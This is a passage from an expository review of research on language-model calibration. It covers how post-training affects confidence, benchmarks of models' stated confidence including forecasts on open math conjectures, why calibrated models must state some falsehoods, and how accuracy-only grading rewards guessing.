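| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3, 30 billion | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.10 | 0.25 |

The post-trained models were also more confident in an answer when the conversation presented it as their own. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues moved an answer from the user's message to the model's reply, the average probability of "True" rose by 16 points. The question and answer stayed the same, so the model had no better evidence that the answer was right.

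Calibration depends on the type of post-training. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one Mistral model and found that supervised fine-tuning left it fairly well calibrated, while further training on preferences between answers made its calibration much worse. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports that rewarding small models only for correct answers made them the most overconfident, while rewards based on the Brier score produced well-calibrated models. Developers can also improve calibration afterwards. In *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), supervised fine-tuning of Qwen3 models already trained with reinforcement learning lowered their average ECE to 0.034.

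Kadavath and colleagues largely fixed the calibration of post-trained models on three tests just by raising the temperature to 2.5. With two options, this turns a 99% probability into 86%. The same option remains the more probable one, and the change adds no information about the question. ECE can therefore improve through rescaling alone, even if confidence separates right answers from wrong ones no better than before.

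### How well do recent models judge their chances?

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models to state their confidence on 200 private multiple-choice questions with four options. Guessing at random and stating 25% would give a Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.103, about the same as a person with internet access and one minute per question, who scored 0.105. Five models did worse than random guessing with 25% confidence.

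Some questions were meant to be unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. The better models tended to give 25% as their confidence on these, although they were right far more often than that. They may have classified these as questions that called for guessing and given the standard figure, while their answers reflected some information about which options were plausible.

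An easy test can make a model look better calibrated than it is. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave several models a chart-reading quiz. GPT-5.6-sol was right 97.1% of the time, and its average stated confidence was 97.9%. It would have done equally well by this comparison if it had stated 98% every time. On harder questions about financial documents, the same model was right only 83% of the time, even when it received only the relevant files. Sánchez reports that models in that setting stated the same confidence whether they were right or wrong.

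Open problems in mathematics can test whether a model can predict its success when no text contains the answer. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose conjectures in geometric analysis that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling. They removed problems that were unclear or already solved, then compared its forecasts with its results on the remaining 87.

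| Forecast | Conjectures | Average forecast | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

The model's forecasts implied that it would solve about 54 of the 87 conjectures, but it solved 9, giving an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.513. The forecasts were much better at ranking the conjectures than at estimating the chance of solving each one. The AUROC was 0.714, and the model solved 4 of the 17 conjectures to which it gave at least a 75% chance, compared with 5 of the other 70.

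The model can't have ranked the conjectures by how often their proofs appeared in its training text, because none did. It may have recognised which problems suited known methods, and that would be useful evidence about its chances of success. But there were only nine successes, and Khaitan and colleagues note that several came from linked problems, so the AUROC is uncertain.

### Why a calibrated model must make some errors

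Kalai and Vempala show that a calibrated base model will state falsehoods even if every sentence in its training text is true. Their argument concerns facts that no rule determines, such as birthdays.

Suppose that the training text contains 1,000 statements of birthdays, and that 200 of them give a fact found nowhere else in the text. If we remove one statement at random, there is a 20% chance that the other 999 don't contain its fact. A new statement from the same source should therefore have about a 20% chance of giving a birthday that isn't in the text. This is the Good–Turing estimate:

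probability of a new fact ≈ facts seen exactly once / total statements.

A calibrated model has to reproduce this proportion, so about 20% of the birthdays it states won't appear in its training text. Nothing in the text shows which of the 365 dates is right for these people, so nearly all of these statements will be false.

A model could avoid the errors by repeating only birthdays from its training text. But it would then no longer be calibrated, because it would give those birthdays 100% of its probability when they make up only about 80% of new statements. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) reports an experiment in which shifting a model's probability towards facts it had learned well made it less calibrated but also led it to state fewer falsehoods.

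Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, extend the result to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". For birthdays, with a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where N is the number of training examples, s is the share of them that are the only example to answer their question, and δ measures miscalibration. With 100 million examples, s = 20% and δ = 0, the model must be wrong at least 18% of the time.

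Calibration in these results means matching how often people state something, and the training text is assumed to be free of errors. The unavoidable errors are about facts missing from that text. Neither a frequency-matcher nor an inherited tracker could supply those facts, so the errors don't help to tell the two apart. The argument also doesn't predict errors about capital cities, which the text names many times, or about arithmetic, which follows rules. Kalai and colleagues add in their 2025 paper that errors about missing facts are inevitable only for base models, since developers can train a model to decline when it is unsure.

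### Why grading by accuracy rewards guessing

Chatbots still guess after post-training, and Kalai and colleagues attribute this partly to how developers test them. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, an answer with probability p of being right earns p points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Even guessing someone's birthday at random earns an average of 1/365 of a point. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined in 2025 gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

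A penalty for errors changes the incentive. If a wrong answer costs L points, answering is worthwhile only when

p − L(1 − p) > 0, or equivalently p > L/(1 + L).

With a penalty of 3 points, a model should answer only if it has more than a 75% chance of being right.

Kalai and colleagues tried to reduce errors on 4,326 short factual questions by having each model answer twice and decline if its answers disagreed. Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers fell from 28% to 9%, but its right answers fell from 71% to 61%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the change.

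They also added the scoring rule to each question. Under rules equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9 points, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 all scored below zero when they answered in the ordinary way, so they would have done better by declining every question. A calibrated model that answered only when its confidence exceeded the required level would have an expected score of at least zero, so all four were overconfident.

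Accuracy comparisons between models can reflect how willing each one is to guess. On the same questions, OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, but it answered almost every question and was wrong more than three quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer. o4-mini's slightly higher accuracy doesn't show that its answers depended more closely on the facts.

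### Confidence as a response to evidence

If a model is less confident when it is wrong, its confidence depends on something that distinguishes its wrong answers from its right ones. A model that tracks truth through text needs to respond to evidence, such as whether sources agree independently and whether a claim fits with other facts. A frequency-matcher can partly imitate this by using the most common answer's share as its confidence. When mistakes are spread across many different answers, a large share is usually a good sign that the answer is true. But if a myth has a 90% share, the frequency-matcher will be 90% confident in it.

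A model's response to hints for mathematical problems is harder to explain by answer shares. Kadavath and colleagues gave a model partial solutions to problems of a kind it had not seen when it learned to predict its success. Both correct and incorrect hints raised its confidence, but correct ones raised it more. The model must therefore have picked up some difference between good and bad reasoning about the problem.

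A model can respond to evidence and still get the facts wrong. The model that Slocum and colleagues trained on the wrong baking temperature had plenty of evidence for its false answer, so high confidence in it would have been reasonable.

Researchers could test whether confidence reflects more than popularity by matching each popular falsehood with an ordinary question whose most common answer is true and has the same share of the training text. If that share were 80%, a frequency-matcher would give both answers 80% confidence, so its AUROC across the pairs would be 0.5. A model that had learned reasons to doubt the falsehoods would be less confident in them and have a higher AUROC.
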